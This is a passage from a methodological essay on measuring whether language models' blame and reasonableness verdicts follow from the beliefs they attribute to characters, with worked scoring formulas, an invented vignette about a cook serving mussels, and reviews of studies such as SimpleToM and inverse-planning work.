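Even when the stories were unchanged, the models failed to give the same verdict three times in a row on 4% to 13% of them. The trivial edits therefore had little effect beyond this noise, but the other changes clearly did. Verdicts that no one was at fault were the most likely to change. An accident with a careful agent is likely to get this verdict, so the most informative version of a belief vignette may also be the least stable. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, changed their verdicts in 19.4% of cases.

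Newer models look steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 short scenarios. The verdict varied over three repeats on at most seven scenarios, and turning on reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts. Each model gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a flip rate of 20%, but clear, short vignettes probably produce fewer flips than long quarrels from Reddit.

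A stable verdict isn't necessarily sound. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), 14.3% of a model's verdicts flipped when the order of the options was swapped, and training the model on moral argument cut that share to 6.6%. But when the same conflict was told from each side, the trained model still sided with both narrators almost as often as before.

### How many rewordings and repeats

A tester usually learns more from rewording a question than from repeating it. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found that one small model's answers were almost completely predictable for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, yet some results changed with the answer labels. Asking that model the same question 100 times would have made its answers look far more settled than they were.

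For a fixed number of ratings, the average is more precise with more wordings and fewer repeats of each. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a rating between wordings and *r* the standard deviation between repeats of one wording. With *W* wordings and *R* repeats of each, the variance of the average rating is *s*²/*W* + *r*²/(*WR*). More repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose *s* is 0.8 points on a 7-point scale and *r* is 0.4. One wording repeated 30 times has a standard error of 0.80 points. Six wordings repeated five times each also produce 30 ratings, but with a standard error of 0.33.

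The published flip rates suggest how many wordings are enough. Suppose each rewording has an independent chance of changing the model's usual verdict. If that chance is 7.5%, as with trivial edits, the majority verdict across three wordings will differ from the usual one less than 2% of the time. If it is 24.3%, as with changes in point of view, the majority across three wordings will differ 15% of the time, and the tester needs nine wordings to bring this below 5%. For a truly borderline story, no number of wordings will produce a clear majority, and the tester should report it as unsettled.

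Repeats are mainly useful for measuring how much the model's answers vary. An answer the model gives a quarter of the time has a 42% chance of not appearing in three repeats, but only a 6% chance of not appearing in ten. It makes sense to run ten or more repeats on a sample of stories and fewer on the rest.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) combined three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repeats, for 60 calls per scenario, each in a fresh session. For a paired test, I suggest nine wordings, each with the rating scale running in both directions, and three repeats, for 54 calls for each question and version.

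Every version of a story should be tested with the same nine wordings, so that an effect common to all versions cancels out when they are compared. The versions should also be run on the same days. Himmelreich asked the same release of GPT-4o an identical question nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. Rewording can't make up for having too few stories. Cushman used eight different settings and treated each as one data point, because even a thousand answers to the story about Jenny don't show whether the result holds in other stories.

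### A complete item

The following item returns to Mara, the cook. The tester takes one option from each row.

| Part | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Mara cooks at a guesthouse, and Tomas has ordered mussels. A careful check finds nearly all bad ones. | (same) |
| Care | Mara checks the mussels carefully. | Mara does not check the mussels. |
| Desire | She does not want Tomas to fall ill. She only wants to get his order out. | She wants Tomas to fall ill. |
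| Belief | She thinks the mussels are all good. | She thinks some are bad and will make Tomas ill. |
| Outcome | She serves them. None is bad, and Tomas stays well. | She serves them. One is bad, and Tomas is ill for two days. |

Combining belief, desire and outcome gives eight versions in which Mara checks the mussels. Two more versions, one for each outcome, cover careless ignorance. In these, she doesn't check the mussels, thinks they are good and wishes Tomas no harm. To imply Mara's belief instead of stating it, the tester can replace the belief sentence with "The shells are closed and smell of the sea" or "Several shells gape open and smell sour".

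The attribution question is "When Mara served the mussels, did she think they would make Tomas ill?" In half the runs, it becomes "did she think they were safe for him to eat?" The verdict questions are "How wrong was Mara's behaviour?", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), and "How much blame does Mara deserve?", from 1 (none at all) to 7 (very much).

Here are invented answers from two coherent models, A and B, for versions in which Mara wishes Tomas no harm. The answers match on her belief and on wrongness but differ on blame.

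| Version | Did she think he would fall ill? | Wrongness | Blame (A) | Blame (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, thinks they are good, Tomas well | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checked, thinks they are good, Tomas ill | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Not checked, thinks they are good, Tomas ill | No | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Checked, thinks some are bad, Tomas well | Yes | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Checked, thinks some are bad, Tomas ill | Yes | 6 | 6 | 7 |

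Model B's blame ratings depend on the outcome, as people's do, while model A's do not. Both models use Mara's belief, because their blame ratings rise sharply when she thinks some mussels are bad, even though the outcome and her care stay the same. A model that wrongly answers that Mara expected the illness and gives her a blame rating of 7 is also coherent. A model is incoherent if it answers that Mara expected no illness after checking carefully, but still gives her the same 7 as when she knew some mussels were bad.

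The versions in which Mara wants Tomas to fall ill reveal a different failure. If a model's blame is high in those versions and low in all the others, including those where she serves mussels she thinks will make him ill, the model is responding to her malice, not her belief.

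## Scoring whether the verdict follows from the attribution

After a model has answered both questions on every version of Mara's story and similar stories, the tester has to score the answers. Some scores need only a count of right answers, but they reveal little about carry-over. Scores that reveal more require extra questions and depend on assumptions that the tester has to check.

### The gap between two accuracies

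Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, divide benchmark questions into two kinds. Explicit questions ask what a character believes or feels. Applied questions ask the model to use that mental state to predict or judge behaviour. The score is the difference:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

A model that gets 95% of attributions and 60% of verdicts right has a gap of 35 points, and some models have wider gaps on SimpleToM. A gap near zero can mean the model is good or bad at both, so Saxena and colleagues report the two accuracies as well. They also separate predictions of behaviour from judgments of it. Showing one model answered examples made its predictions much better and its judgments worse, which an average would have hidden.

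The gap's main flaw is that it compares totals, not answers about the same story. The two invented models described earlier each gave 80 right attributions and 80 fitting verdicts, so both have a gap of zero, although one gave verdicts that conflict with its attributions in 40 of 100 stories. A large gap is also hard to interpret, because the applied questions may be harder than the explicit ones. They may also be easier. On DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over time, one model scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions, probably because they were easier and not because it could use mental states it had failed to identify.

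### Verdicts on stories the model understood

An obvious improvement is to count verdicts only where the attribution was right:

score = stories with a right attribution and a fitting verdict ÷ stories with a right attribution

This score differs between the two invented models. Each understood 80 stories, and Model 1 gave fitting verdicts in all 80 (100%), while Model 2 did so in 60 (75%).

But the score leaves out the stories with wrong attributions, which show whether a verdict follows the model's own answer or the correct one. In the 20 stories with wrong attributions, Model 1 gave no fitting verdicts and Model 2 gave 20. A fitting verdict after a wrong attribution is evidence against carry-over, so it makes sense to compute the same percentage for these stories and subtract it from the score. The result is 100 points for Model 1 and −25 for Model 2.

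Even this difference can mislead, since a confusing story may cause both errors independently. Frontier models also make few wrong attributions on simple stories, and three misunderstood stories in a hundred are too few to learn much from. A model that blames Mara for carelessness may also lose points even though it took her belief into account.

### Regressing the verdict on the attribution

Ratings contain more information than right and wrong answers. The tester can ask for the probability, from 0 to 1, that Mara expected the illness, and for blame from 0 to 100, and then fit this equation:

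blame = *a* + *b* × attribution + *c* × outcome

The outcome is 1 if Tomas falls ill and 0 if he doesn't. The coefficient *b* is the number of points by which blame rises as the model's own attribution goes from 0 to 1, with the outcome held fixed. Here are some invented answers:

| Version | Attribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks they are good, Tomas well | 0.1 | 7 |
| Thinks they are good, Tomas ill | 0.3 | 31 |
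| Thinks some are bad, Tomas well | 0.9 | 63 |
| Thinks some are bad, Tomas ill | 0.9 | 73 |

The equation fits exactly with *a* = 0, *b* = 70 and *c* = 10. When Mara thinks the mussels are good, the illness raises blame by 24 points. Ten of these come from the outcome itself, and the other 14 correspond to the rise in the attribution from 0.1 to 0.3.

Mediation analysis generalises this calculation. Averaged over the two beliefs, the illness raises the attribution by 0.1 and blame by 17 points. Multiplying 0.1 by 70 gives 7, so by this analysis 7 of the 17 points pass through the attribution. This suggests, but does not establish, that the model inferred from the illness that Mara may have known, and then blamed her for it.

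The ratings don't prove this. The same equation can be rearranged to read

attribution = (blame − 10 × outcome) ÷ 70

and it fits just as well. On this reading, the model blamed Mara first and attributed the knowledge to match. Or perhaps some phrase in the story raised both ratings, and neither affected the other. The tester chose what Mara thought and what happened to Tomas, but not the model's attribution, so the link between attribution and blame is only a correlation. If the tester asked the two questions in separate conversations, the written attribution can't have caused the verdict at all.

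Two practical problems make *b* hard to estimate. First, random variation in the attributions pulls the estimate towards zero. If a fifth of their variance is noise, *b* will come out at least a fifth too small. Second, a strong model will nearly always attribute whatever belief the story states, so a regression cannot separate the effect of the attribution from the effect of the wording. Stories that imply the belief instead of stating it help with the second problem.

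### The verdict implied by the model's own answers

A stronger test is to supply the belief and see what the model does with it. This takes four questions, each in a new conversation:

- How likely is it that Mara knew the mussels would make Tomas ill? (*p*)
- How much blame does she deserve, if the story adds that she knew? (*K*)
- How much blame does she deserve, if the story adds that she did not know? (*N*)
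- How much blame does she deserve in the original story?

The first three answers imply a verdict for the original story:

implied blame = *p* × *K* + (1 − *p*) × *N*

Suppose the model gives a 10% chance that Mara knew. It assigns blame of 90 if told that she knew and 15 if told that she did not. The implied blame is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5. If the model answers 70 when asked directly, 47.5 points are unexplained. The model would have to put the chance that she knew at (70 − 15) ÷ (90 − 15), or about 73%, to justify a rating of 70.

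The tester should use the versions with implied beliefs, because the original story has to leave the belief open. If it states that Mara thinks the mussels are good, adding that she knew they were bad contradicts it. Where a character might have suspected something without knowing it, the tester can add suspicion as a third possibility and weight each blame rating by its probability. If the chances are 10% that she knew, 20% that she suspected and 70% that she had no idea, and the matching blame ratings are 90, 60 and 10, the implied blame is 9 + 12 + 7 = 28.

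Asking the model for *K* and *N* keeps blame for negligence from counting as incoherence. Suppose that in another version Mara never checks the mussels, and the model assigns blame of 55 even when told that she did not know. With the same 10% chance that she knew, the implied blame is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 55 = 58.5, so a direct answer of 70 leaves 11.5 points unexplained. A tester who assumed that an ignorant agent deserves no blame would calculate an implied blame of 9 and call the other 61 points incoherent. The model's standard of care for kitchen hygiene may be too strict, but the score should not penalize that.

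A model can get a perfect result without using beliefs at all. If it assigns a blame of 70 whatever it is told about Mara's knowledge, its implied blame and its direct answer are both 70, so nothing is unexplained. The tester should therefore always report *K* − *N* as well, which is 75 points in the illustration and zero for this model.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

When a story doesn't state what Mara believed, the model has to work out *p* from clues, including what she does. The standard account of how to do this is inverse planning. An observer assumes that people choose sensible actions given what they believe and want, and then asks which beliefs and desires would have made the observed action a sensible choice. In symbols:

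P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the prior, or how likely each combination seemed before the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each combination, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

Suppose an observer initially gives a 20% chance that Mara thinks the mussels are bad and, separately, a 2% chance that she wants Tomas to fall ill. Then she serves them. With invented chances of serving in each case, the calculation looks like this:

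| Belief and desire | Prior | Chance she would serve them | After she serves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks good, wishes no harm | 78.4% | 95% | 96.3% |
| Thinks good, wishes harm | 1.6% | 95% | 2.0% |
| Thinks bad, wishes no harm | 19.6% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Thinks bad, wishes harm | 0.4% | 95% | 0.5% |

Once the cook serves the mussels, the chance that she thinks they are bad falls from 20% to under 2%, because few cooks would serve mussels they thought were bad. But if she does think they are bad, the chance that she wishes Tomas harm rises from 2% to about 28%. An action can therefore be evidence about belief and desire together, and a model that attributes them separately may miss the connection.

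A model's direct attribution can be far from what its own estimates imply. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a story about someone who walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to eat at a Chinese one, although a Mexican one is also open. The best explanation is that this person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Asked directly to divide its confidence among 20 explanations, GPT-4o gave this one 1.2% on average. When GPT-4o instead estimated how likely each move would be under each explanation, and the estimates were combined using Bayes' rule (the calculation in the table above), the same explanation got 48.4%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning at each step, since just asking the model to reason before answering raised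 the figure from 1.2% to 11.9%.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of this procedure by having a language model propose a few possible beliefs and goals, discard the unlikely ones and estimate each probability that the formula needs. A tester could use such a system to compute the attribution that a model's own estimates imply, and compare it with the one the model gives.

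### From inferred intention to permissibility

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how people use inverse planning to reach moral verdicts in trolley problems.

The model represents the agent's decision as a diagram of her options, what each would cause and how much she values the results. It finds her best plan, then works out which results she intended by deleting parts of the diagram and planning again. Say she throws a switch to divert the trolley from five people towards one. If the side track were empty, she would still throw the switch, so the one person's death is a side effect. She intends to save the five, because she would have no reason to throw the switch if they weren't there.

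An observer doesn't know what the agent values. The agent may hate the man on the side track, or care more about her brother than about strangers. The model therefore draws many possible sets of desires and norms, works out what an agent with each set would do, and keeps the sets that predict what she did. The inferred probability that she intended harm is the share of the remaining sets in which she did.

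To turn this probability into a judgment of permissibility, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use an S-shaped curve. If *h* is the probability that the agent intended harm, then

permissibility from intention = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−7 × (1 − *h* − 0.7)))

| Chance she intended harm | Permissibility from intention |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.01 |

The final judgment gives this number a weight of 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to a second curve, based on the number of lives saved minus the number lost. If an agent saves five people but one dies as a result, and there is a 10% chance that she intended harm, the result is about 0.80.

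The researchers compared the model's results with 100 people's answers about 11 arrangements of the tracks, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each. People said whether throwing the switch was permissible and whether the agent did it in order to kill those on the side track. The model's results correlated with their answers at 0.97, and a version with only three adjustable parameters reached 0.95. With so few arrangements and several adjustable parameters, these correlations show that the model can fit people's judgments but not that it would predict new ones. The agents weren't mistaken about who was on the tracks, so the experiment tested the role of intention in permissibility but not that of false beliefs. It also didn't measure blame.

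### Does blame average over uncertainty?

The formula for implied blame assumes that blame averages linearly over uncertainty, so a judge who thinks there is a 10% chance that Mara knew should go 10% of the way from the verdict for ignorance to the verdict for knowledge. No theorem requires this of blame. A similar rule does hold for probabilities, by the law of iterated expectations, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses it to check whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent.

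The curve from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues is not linear. It concerns permissibility and intention, but borrowing its shape for blame and knowledge gives some idea of how much the assumption matters. With *K* = 90 and *N* = 15 as before:

| Chance that Mara knew | Implied blame, linear | Implied blame, curved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 30% | 37.5 | 48 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 74 |

At 10% the two rules agree, so the curve doesn't explain a direct answer of 70. Even on the curve, that answer would require a 46% chance that Mara knew. At 30% or 50%, though, a model that follows the curve would seem incoherent to a tester who assumed a straight line. A judge who presumes innocence would depart from the line in the other direction, assigning little blame until fairly sure that she knew.

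A tester can check the assumption that blame changes linearly with the probability of knowledge by adding a sentence such as "There is a 30% chance that Mara knew," asking the model for a blame rating, and repeating this with other percentages. If the ratings don't lie on a straight line, the tester can read the implied blame off the curve they form instead.

### Shifting beliefs and noisy answers

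An unexplained difference can arise because the model fails to apply its attribution or because it changes the attribution when asked for a verdict. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separated these two causes for practical decisions. In one case, a model estimates the chance that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for missing a dropout, the model should offer support whenever the chance is at least 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%.

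Yamin and colleagues asked six small open-weight models for the probability that a student would drop out, based on the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they added the costs and asked for a decision and the probability again. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. The probabilities shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 more than chance variation would explain, although the costs have no bearing on whether the student drops out. Reasoning first reduced the contradictions to 5–8% in the three most coherent models, though their probabilities still shifted.

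The same method works for blame. Suppose we ask the model from the illustration for the probability again along with its verdict, and it now gives a 60% chance that Mara knew. The implied blame becomes 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 15 = 60. Of the 47.5 unexplained points, 37.5 correspond to the change in attribution, and the other 10 reflect a failure to apply the new attribution. However, the model may have raised the probability to justify a verdict it had already reached, so the 37.5 points don't show that the new attribution produced the blame.

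Some difference will appear even in a coherent model, because answers vary from one run to the next. Yamin and colleagues calculate how large the average difference would be from this variation alone, and compare their results with it. For implied blame, the variance to expect, with one answer to each question, is approximately

*s*²(direct) + *p*² × *s*²(*K*) + (1 − *p*)² × *s*²(*N*) + (*K* − *N*)² × *s*²(*p*)

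where each *s* is the standard deviation of that answer over repeated runs. Suppose it is 8 points for the direct verdict, 5 for each of the other two verdicts and 0.05 for the probability. In the illustration, a perfectly coherent model would then still be off by about 8 points on average. Averaging five answers to each question reduces this to about 3.5, far below 47.5.

Separate conversations can also add another kind of error. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in different conversations often break basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, while stronger models mostly follow these rules within one conversation. Sometimes also asking how likely it is that Mara did *not* know would show whether the two answers add up to 100%.

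A model may also use a belief without treating it as an exact probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and forecasting social science experiments. They tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers. The number predicted answers well for the most capable models. For the best of them, one stated probability had over 90% of that number's predictive power, which suggests that *p* is a reasonable measure of what a strong model believes.

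Weaker models were less predictable, but their decisions still tended to follow the inferred belief. They often switched decisions at the wrong probability, for example by requiring a higher one when the choice was framed as a bet. A model like this could assign blame that differs greatly from what its attributions imply and still be using those attributions. Suppose the implied blame in four stories is 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the direct answers are 50, 60, 70 and 80. The average difference is 15 points, but the correlation is perfect. Reporting both numbers distinguishes a model with a skewed scale from one whose verdicts are unrelated to its attributions.

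### GPT-4o in two matched story worlds

Muchovej and colleagues used inverse planning to test whether GPT-4o's attributions fit its predictions. They used two matched story worlds. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box and a distant basket of fruit. In the other, the character chooses between two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each film is an action film, a romance or both. The films last two hours, so the character can see only one.

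In a draft of the paper, Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o's predictions matched the humanlike model's in 87% of the fruit situations but only 60% of the film situations. The 87% is less impressive given that GPT-4o also agreed 74% of the time with a rule that always chooses the box.

The researchers then told GPT-4o what the character did and asked what the character believed, liked, or both. They scored the answers in three ways. First, they correlated the answers between the two worlds. Second, they checked whether, according to GPT-4o's own predictions, the inferred mental state would lead to the action it was supposed to explain. Third, and most strictly, they used Bayes' rule to compute the right inference from GPT-4o's predictions and correlated it with GPT-4o's answer. The last column comes from an earlier paper, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models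 Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*.

| Inference | Correlation between worlds | Explains the action, fruit | Explains the action, films | Correlation with Bayes' rule, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 78% | 81% | 0.03 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 58% | 83% | 0.57 |
| Both jointly | 0.39 | 56% | 89% | 0.13 |

In the fruit world, none of the three inferences correlated positively with the results of Bayes' rule.

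Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences, which seems too strong for the film world. The questions pair each situation with both possible actions, so a model that ignored the action when inferring the mental state would still explain the action about half the time. The fruit results for desires, and for beliefs and desires jointly, are close to that level, but the film results are far above it. Even a coherent model might not reach 100%. If the character likes both fruits, the box always contains one they like, so no belief would explain a walk to the basket.

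The comparison with Bayes' rule is also hard to interpret because the formulas in the 2025 paper treat every belief and every desire as equally likely beforehand. GPT-4o's answers may reflect a reasonable assumption that characters are likely to be right about what is in the box, in which case they would differ from the computed answers without being incoherent. The low correlation between worlds for desires is harder to explain away, since the two worlds are logically identical.

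None of this work measured verdicts. A model could predict actions inconsistently and still blame people according to the beliefs it attributes to them. But the results suggest that a model's attribution in one story may be a poor guide to its attribution in an equivalent one, especially for desires. If so, its verdicts could differ between matched stories even when each verdict follows from the attribution in that story. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that more capable models are more coherent. To test whether this extends to blame, a tester could write an exact counterpart to Mara's story, perhaps about a mechanic who returns a car believing its brakes are sound, and compare the attribution, the implied blame and the direct blame across the two.

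## Models that know the agent was unaware and still call the act unreasonable

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked language models three questions about each of 1,147 very short stories: whether a character knows about a hidden problem, what the character will do next, and whether doing it is reasonable. Most models correctly answered that the character was unaware of the problem, but then called the character's behaviour unreasonable. The first version of the study covered ten models, and the version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 covers 21. The test is paired, since each model answers the questions about awareness and reasonableness for the same story, though the verdict concerns reasonableness rather than blame.

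### The stories and the questions

Each story has two sentences. The first reveals a hidden problem, and the second describes someone acting without knowing about it. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and a shopper picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model chooses between two answers to each question:

- Awareness: Is the shopper likely to be aware of the mouldy chips? (Correct answer: no.)
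- Behaviour: Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgment: She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model can't answer the awareness question by finding a sentence about the character's beliefs. It has to work out that nobody can see through the can.

Gu and colleagues chose ten kinds of situation in which one person naturally lacks information, such as faulty second-hand goods, cheating in an exam on another floor, and injuries under someone's clothes. Four language models suggested characters and objects and wrote 3,600 stories, varying how serious the hidden problem was. In the example that Gu and colleagues gave the models, a bag of chips contains mould, a dead cockroach or several fried rats.

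Three crowdworkers, drawn from the 19 of 100 applicants who passed a qualifying test, checked each story. They judged whether the problem was unusual, whether the character would be unlikely to notice it, and whether one of the two possible next actions fitted only an unaware character and the other only an aware one. Gu and colleagues dropped a story if any worker answered "no" to any question, which left just under a third. The check on noticing removes most stories in which the character was careless, so presumed negligence is a less likely explanation for harsh verdicts here than in many of the experiments with children.

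The workers did not, however, say whether the character's action was reasonable. Gu and colleagues inferred the correct answer from the character's lack of awareness. They checked it only on a separate sample of 50 stories, five of each kind, collecting one person's answer to each of the 150 questions. They report that people did well on all three questions, with a much smaller drop from awareness to judgment than the models showed. With 50 verdicts, a human score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. That is enough to show that people differ greatly from GPT-4o, but one answer per story can't show which stories people would disagree about.

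### What the models answered

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 12 of the models. The last four reason at length before answering.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
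| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

Almost every model did well on awareness, but even the best did much worse on judgment. GPT-5's two scores are 58.5 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval of 55.7 to 61.4. This interval is probably too narrow, because Gu and colleagues treated each story as independent, even though the models that wrote the stories produced up to a dozen about the same characters and objects. But a gap this large would remain after allowing for that.

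Larger models did not reliably give better verdicts. Llama 3.1 405B did far worse on judgment than the 8B version. Reasoning seems to help, but unevenly. OpenAI's o1-preview beat the later o1 by 27 points on judgment, and setting o1 to reason harder raised its score by less than one point. Assigning the model a role made little difference. GPT-4o's judgment score stayed between 15% and 18% whether the instructions described it as a lawyer, a factory worker, an atheist philosopher, a psychology student or a psychologist. The lawyer role helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet most, but only raised its score from 24.9% to 32.0%.

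### Scores worse than guessing

Tossing a coin to answer the judgment question would give a score of about 50%, and over 1,147 stories, 95% of such scores would fall between 47% and 53%. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, calling the behaviour reasonable in about 175 stories and unreasonable in about 972. Chance can't plausibly explain such a low score, so something must have pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

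Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, scored 49.3%, about what guessing would produce. Gu and colleagues suspect that this model and three other small ones were not making meaningful judgments. A score near 50% therefore doesn't necessarily show better moral judgment than GPT-4o's 15.3%.

A very low judgment score shows that a model's errors are systematic, but not what causes them. "Reasonable" is the correct answer in every story, so the score is the percentage of stories in which the model chose that answer. A model could score close to zero because it judges the shopper by the mould rather than by what she knows, because it disapproves of everyone, or because it tends to pick the negative answer.

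Scores far below 50% on the behaviour question are more informative, because neither answer is a "no". GPT-3.5 got only 7.6% right, so it nearly always predicted that people would respond to a problem they could not know about. It may have failed to consider what the character knows, but the wording of the answers may also contribute. "Report the moldy chips" repeats the story's most striking detail and "pay for the chips" leaves it out, so a model that favours the answer closest to the story's wording would make the same mistake.

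### Where models first go wrong

Gu and colleagues also recorded which question each model got wrong first on each story, taking awareness first, then behaviour, then judgment. For most models, very few stories had all three answers right. The three overall scores are enough to work out roughly how many stories fall into each group:

| Model | Wrong on awareness | First wrong on behaviour | First wrong on judgment | All correct |
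|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 40–42% | 46–58% | 0–10% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 46–51% | 30–50% | 0–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 31–33% | 40–67% | 0–25% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 12–16% | 20–41% | 39–60% |

In at least 40% of the stories (fourth column), Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the character was unaware, correctly predicted what an unaware person would do, and then called that action unreasonable. These cases are hard to explain as an inability to apply the character's ignorance beyond the awareness question. Either the model had some other way of predicting the action, or something specific to the verdict went wrong.

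The researchers chose the order of the questions, though, and a model need not predict behaviour before judging it. Llama 3.1 8B seems to answer the two questions independently. Gu and colleagues report that it got behaviour wrong and judgment right in 33% of stories, and the reverse in 17%. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 34% and 17% from its overall scores. It would therefore be misleading to describe this model's judgment errors as failures at the last step of a chain of reasoning.

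### Differences between kinds of story

Models predicted behaviour best in stories about healthcare products with undisclosed drawbacks. In one, a sports therapist who knows that a recovery cream contains a banned substance praises it to an athlete. Models tended to predict correctly that the athlete would buy the cream, but judged the purchase unreasonable. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert in stories about health. But a model alert to the danger might be expected to predict that the athlete would avoid the cream. A simpler explanation is that a purchase is the obvious next event after a sales pitch, so a model can predict it without considering what the athlete knows.

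Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave somewhat better but still poor verdicts when an opaque container hid the problem, as with yoghurt in a KFC bag. These stories resemble the Smarties task, a well-known false-belief test in which a sweet packet contains something unexpected. Gu and colleagues think the resemblance may explain the higher scores. If so, some correct verdicts may come from familiarity with the test rather than from using the character's belief.

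o1-preview was close to perfect on all three questions for the healthcare stories and for those about containers with misleading labels. Its overall judgment score of 59.5% therefore combines near-perfect results on some kinds of story with much worse results on others. Small differences between kinds of story deserve little weight, however. The dataset has 168 stories about groceries but only 37 about hidden injuries and other physical conditions, and a score based on 37 stories can have a margin of error of 16 points.

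### What "reasonable" might mean

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer what a character knows but can't reliably apply it. For the verdicts, that conclusion depends on how the models interpreted the judgment question. Buying the chips was reasonable given what the shopper knew, but it was also a bad purchase. Someone who took "reasonable" to mean "wise, given the facts" could call it unreasonable without contradicting themselves.

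Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to see whether the original wording had caused the low scores. Some asked whether the character's choice was wrong, and others offered answers such as "irresponsible" in place of "not reasonable". Someone who buys bad food through no fault of their own may have made an unwise purchase, but they haven't been irresponsible. None of the three models scored above 30% with any of the wordings, which is good evidence that the word "reasonable" alone didn't cause the problem.

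But every wording they list has another possible flaw. In the full question, the character did one thing "and not" the other. The shopper, for example, paid for the chips and did not report the mould. In some versions, she "chose" to do so. You can't choose not to report something you know nothing about, so a model might infer from the question that she knew about the mould after all, and base its verdict on that. People presumably answered the same questions without being misled, but models may read them differently. A tester could check this by leaving out the alternative and asking only whether it was reasonable to pay.

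Some of the verdicts that count as errors are also defensible. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. The model had to judge whether it was reasonable for the coworker to expect William to accept enthusiastically instead of suggesting that he see a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to reason about what each person knew, noted that the story doesn't say whether the coworker knew about the bite. It still called the coworker unreasonable, because one shouldn't assume someone will be enthusiastic. That standard may be harsh, but it doesn't depend on the bite. We can't be sure the model was applying it, since the written reasoning may not show what determined the answer. But a score based only on the final answer would treat the model as having overlooked the coworker's lack of knowledge.

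### Reasonableness and blame

Even if models misjudge reasonableness, they might not misjudge blame. The shopper who buys the chips harms nobody except perhaps herself, so it would be strange to ask how much blame she deserves. The same is true of the athlete and of people who buy faulty second-hand goods. The judgment question in these stories is more about whether someone made a sensible decision than whether they did something morally wrong.

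Gu and colleagues connect their results to blame through an imagined case in which Alice packs carrots for her husband's lunch, not knowing that they are contaminated, and he dies. A bad AI judge assumes that she knew and concludes that she acted wrongly. This is a good example of what might go wrong, but SimpleToM doesn't test it. The imagined judge also makes a different mistake from the models in the experiment, because it is wrong about what Alice knew, whereas the models usually answered correctly when asked what the character knew.

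People weigh beliefs and outcomes differently when judging wrongness than when judging blame, so there is little reason to assume that a model's results for reasonableness would carry over unchanged to blame. The gap might be smaller for blame, because asking about blame focuses attention on the person and what they knew. Or it might be larger, because blame usually follows actual harm, and a death is harder to disregard than mouldy chips.

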